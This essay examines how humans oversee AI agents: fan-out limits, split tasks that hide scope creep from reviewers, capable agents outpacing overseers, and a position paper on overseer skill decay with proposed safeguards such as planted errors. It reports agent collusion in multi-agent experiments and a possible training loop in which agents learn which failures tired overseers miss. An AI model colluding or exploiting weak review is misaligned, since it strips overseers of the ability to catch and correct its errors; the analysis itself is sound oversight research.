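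This is a problem for anyone who oversees agents one at a time. Suppose the company splits the database move among four agents, and each makes one of the four changes in version B. Each trajectory then contains only one edit outside its task, with a sensible reason for it. An overseer would have to compare all four trajectories to see the growing scope that might have alerted them.

A lead agent makes the person's job look simpler, because there is only one agent to talk to. The person then depends on the lead to divide the work properly and to pass on bad news. If the lead misunderstands the request, it can spread the mistake to 999 helpers before anybody has read its first report.

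### When the agent is better than the overseer

Even one agent can be too much for a person to oversee if it is capable enough. Better agents make fewer mistakes, so they can work longer without attention. If neglect time (how long an agent can work unattended) rises from 20 minutes to 200 and each interaction still takes two minutes, fan-out (the number of agents one person can oversee) rises from 11 to 101. But an agent that solves the easy problems will bring the person only the hard ones. If each of those takes 20 minutes to understand, fan-out falls back to 11, and the overseer spends the whole day on difficult questions about the agents' work.

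The remaining errors are also rarer, which alone makes people more likely to miss them, and probably harder to recognise. Mathematics gives some idea of how hard it can be to find mistakes in expert work. When Andrew Wiles presented his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, several mathematicians began checking it intensively, and two months passed before a question from one of them exposed a critical gap. Axiom's project turned up 34 noteworthy problems in the published proof of the classification, and many misprints and other small slips. These were human errors, and agents may make different ones. But the reviewers were among the few people qualified to find them, and most people who oversee agents don't have comparable expertise.

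On the third day of Anthropic's August run, one agent planned a proof on the assumption that the denominators in certain series stay within a limit. Another agent pointed out that they don't, and the first checked, agreed and dropped the plan. A person who hadn't studied these functions would have had no way to tell which agent was right. Anthropic published this and many other excerpts from Claude's reasoning with a note that it hadn't independently verified the mathematics in them.

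An overseer who can't follow an agent's work can still ask for evidence they can check without the agent's expertise. A database engineer who can't follow an agent's conversion code can ask it to convert a thousand records and then convert them back, and compare the result with the originals. A second agent can look for faults, as in the mathematics, although two agents may share a blind spot, and Anthropic's experiments with groups of agents found collusion. The overseer can also judge the scope of the work, because they can notice that the agent has touched the billing system without knowing how it did so.

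More capable agents also tend to get more access. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) separates the risk of an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Better training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood, while the potential damage grows with capability. By May 2026, Anthropic routinely gave Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, which it would have refused to do a year earlier.

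### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the problem gets worse over time because "oversight degrades the overseer". Like Bainbridge, they expect people to lose skill and awareness as automation takes over the work, and to lose more as agents improve and need help less often.

They also describe a feedback loop through the agent's training, which can arise without anyone intending it. Developers often use people's approval as a sign that an agent did well. A tired overseer approves a confident, easily skimmed plan without examining it, and if that approval counts as success, training favours more such plans, which make the next overseer even less careful. An agent might even learn which failures people tend to overlook.

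The paper is a position paper with no experiment, and its evidence is stronger for some links than for others. Much of that evidence comes from people who use AI for other things, such as a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Such findings don't show that a person who has supervised agents for a year catches fewer bad steps than before. The training loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues describe it only as a possibility.

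They respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines, by pointing out that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions. They partly agree that better tools would help, but note that explanations and logs are useful only to someone who still has the attention and skill to use them.

That answer is weaker when a tool does the judging itself. Lean checks the thousandth proof as strictly as the first, and it can reject a bad one even if the overseer's skills are rusty. The best reply to the paper builds on this and counts the errors that get through, however much the overseer declines. Suppose an agent makes ten bad steps in every 1,000 and an alert person catches 60%, roughly the rate in Yan's first group, so four get through. A better agent makes one bad step in 1,000, and its bored overseer catches 13.6%, the rate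 among Anthropic's testers. On average 0.86 get through, so the company is better off even though the overseer has become much worse.

The reply holds only if the errors do similar damage. In this example, the company loses its advantage once the average missed error does about 4.7 times as much harm as before. An agent's errors could easily pass that mark if it moves from editing a test file to administering a production database. The better agent's errors may also be the kind that no checker covers, since developers will have automated the easy checks first.

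Employers can limit the decline even while its size is disputed. Mitchell and colleagues propose that overseers regularly do the underlying work without AI, rotate between tasks and take enforced breaks. They also suggest planting known errors and sending anyone who misses them for a break or retraining. These measures still work when an overseer's judgement is already slipping, because someone else sets the schedule. However, tracking how carefully people review is workplace surveillance, and an employer could use the results in performance evaluations. The cheapest measure for the company with the database may be to have its engineers move a small one by hand a few times a year, so that someone still knows which folder should hold the backup.
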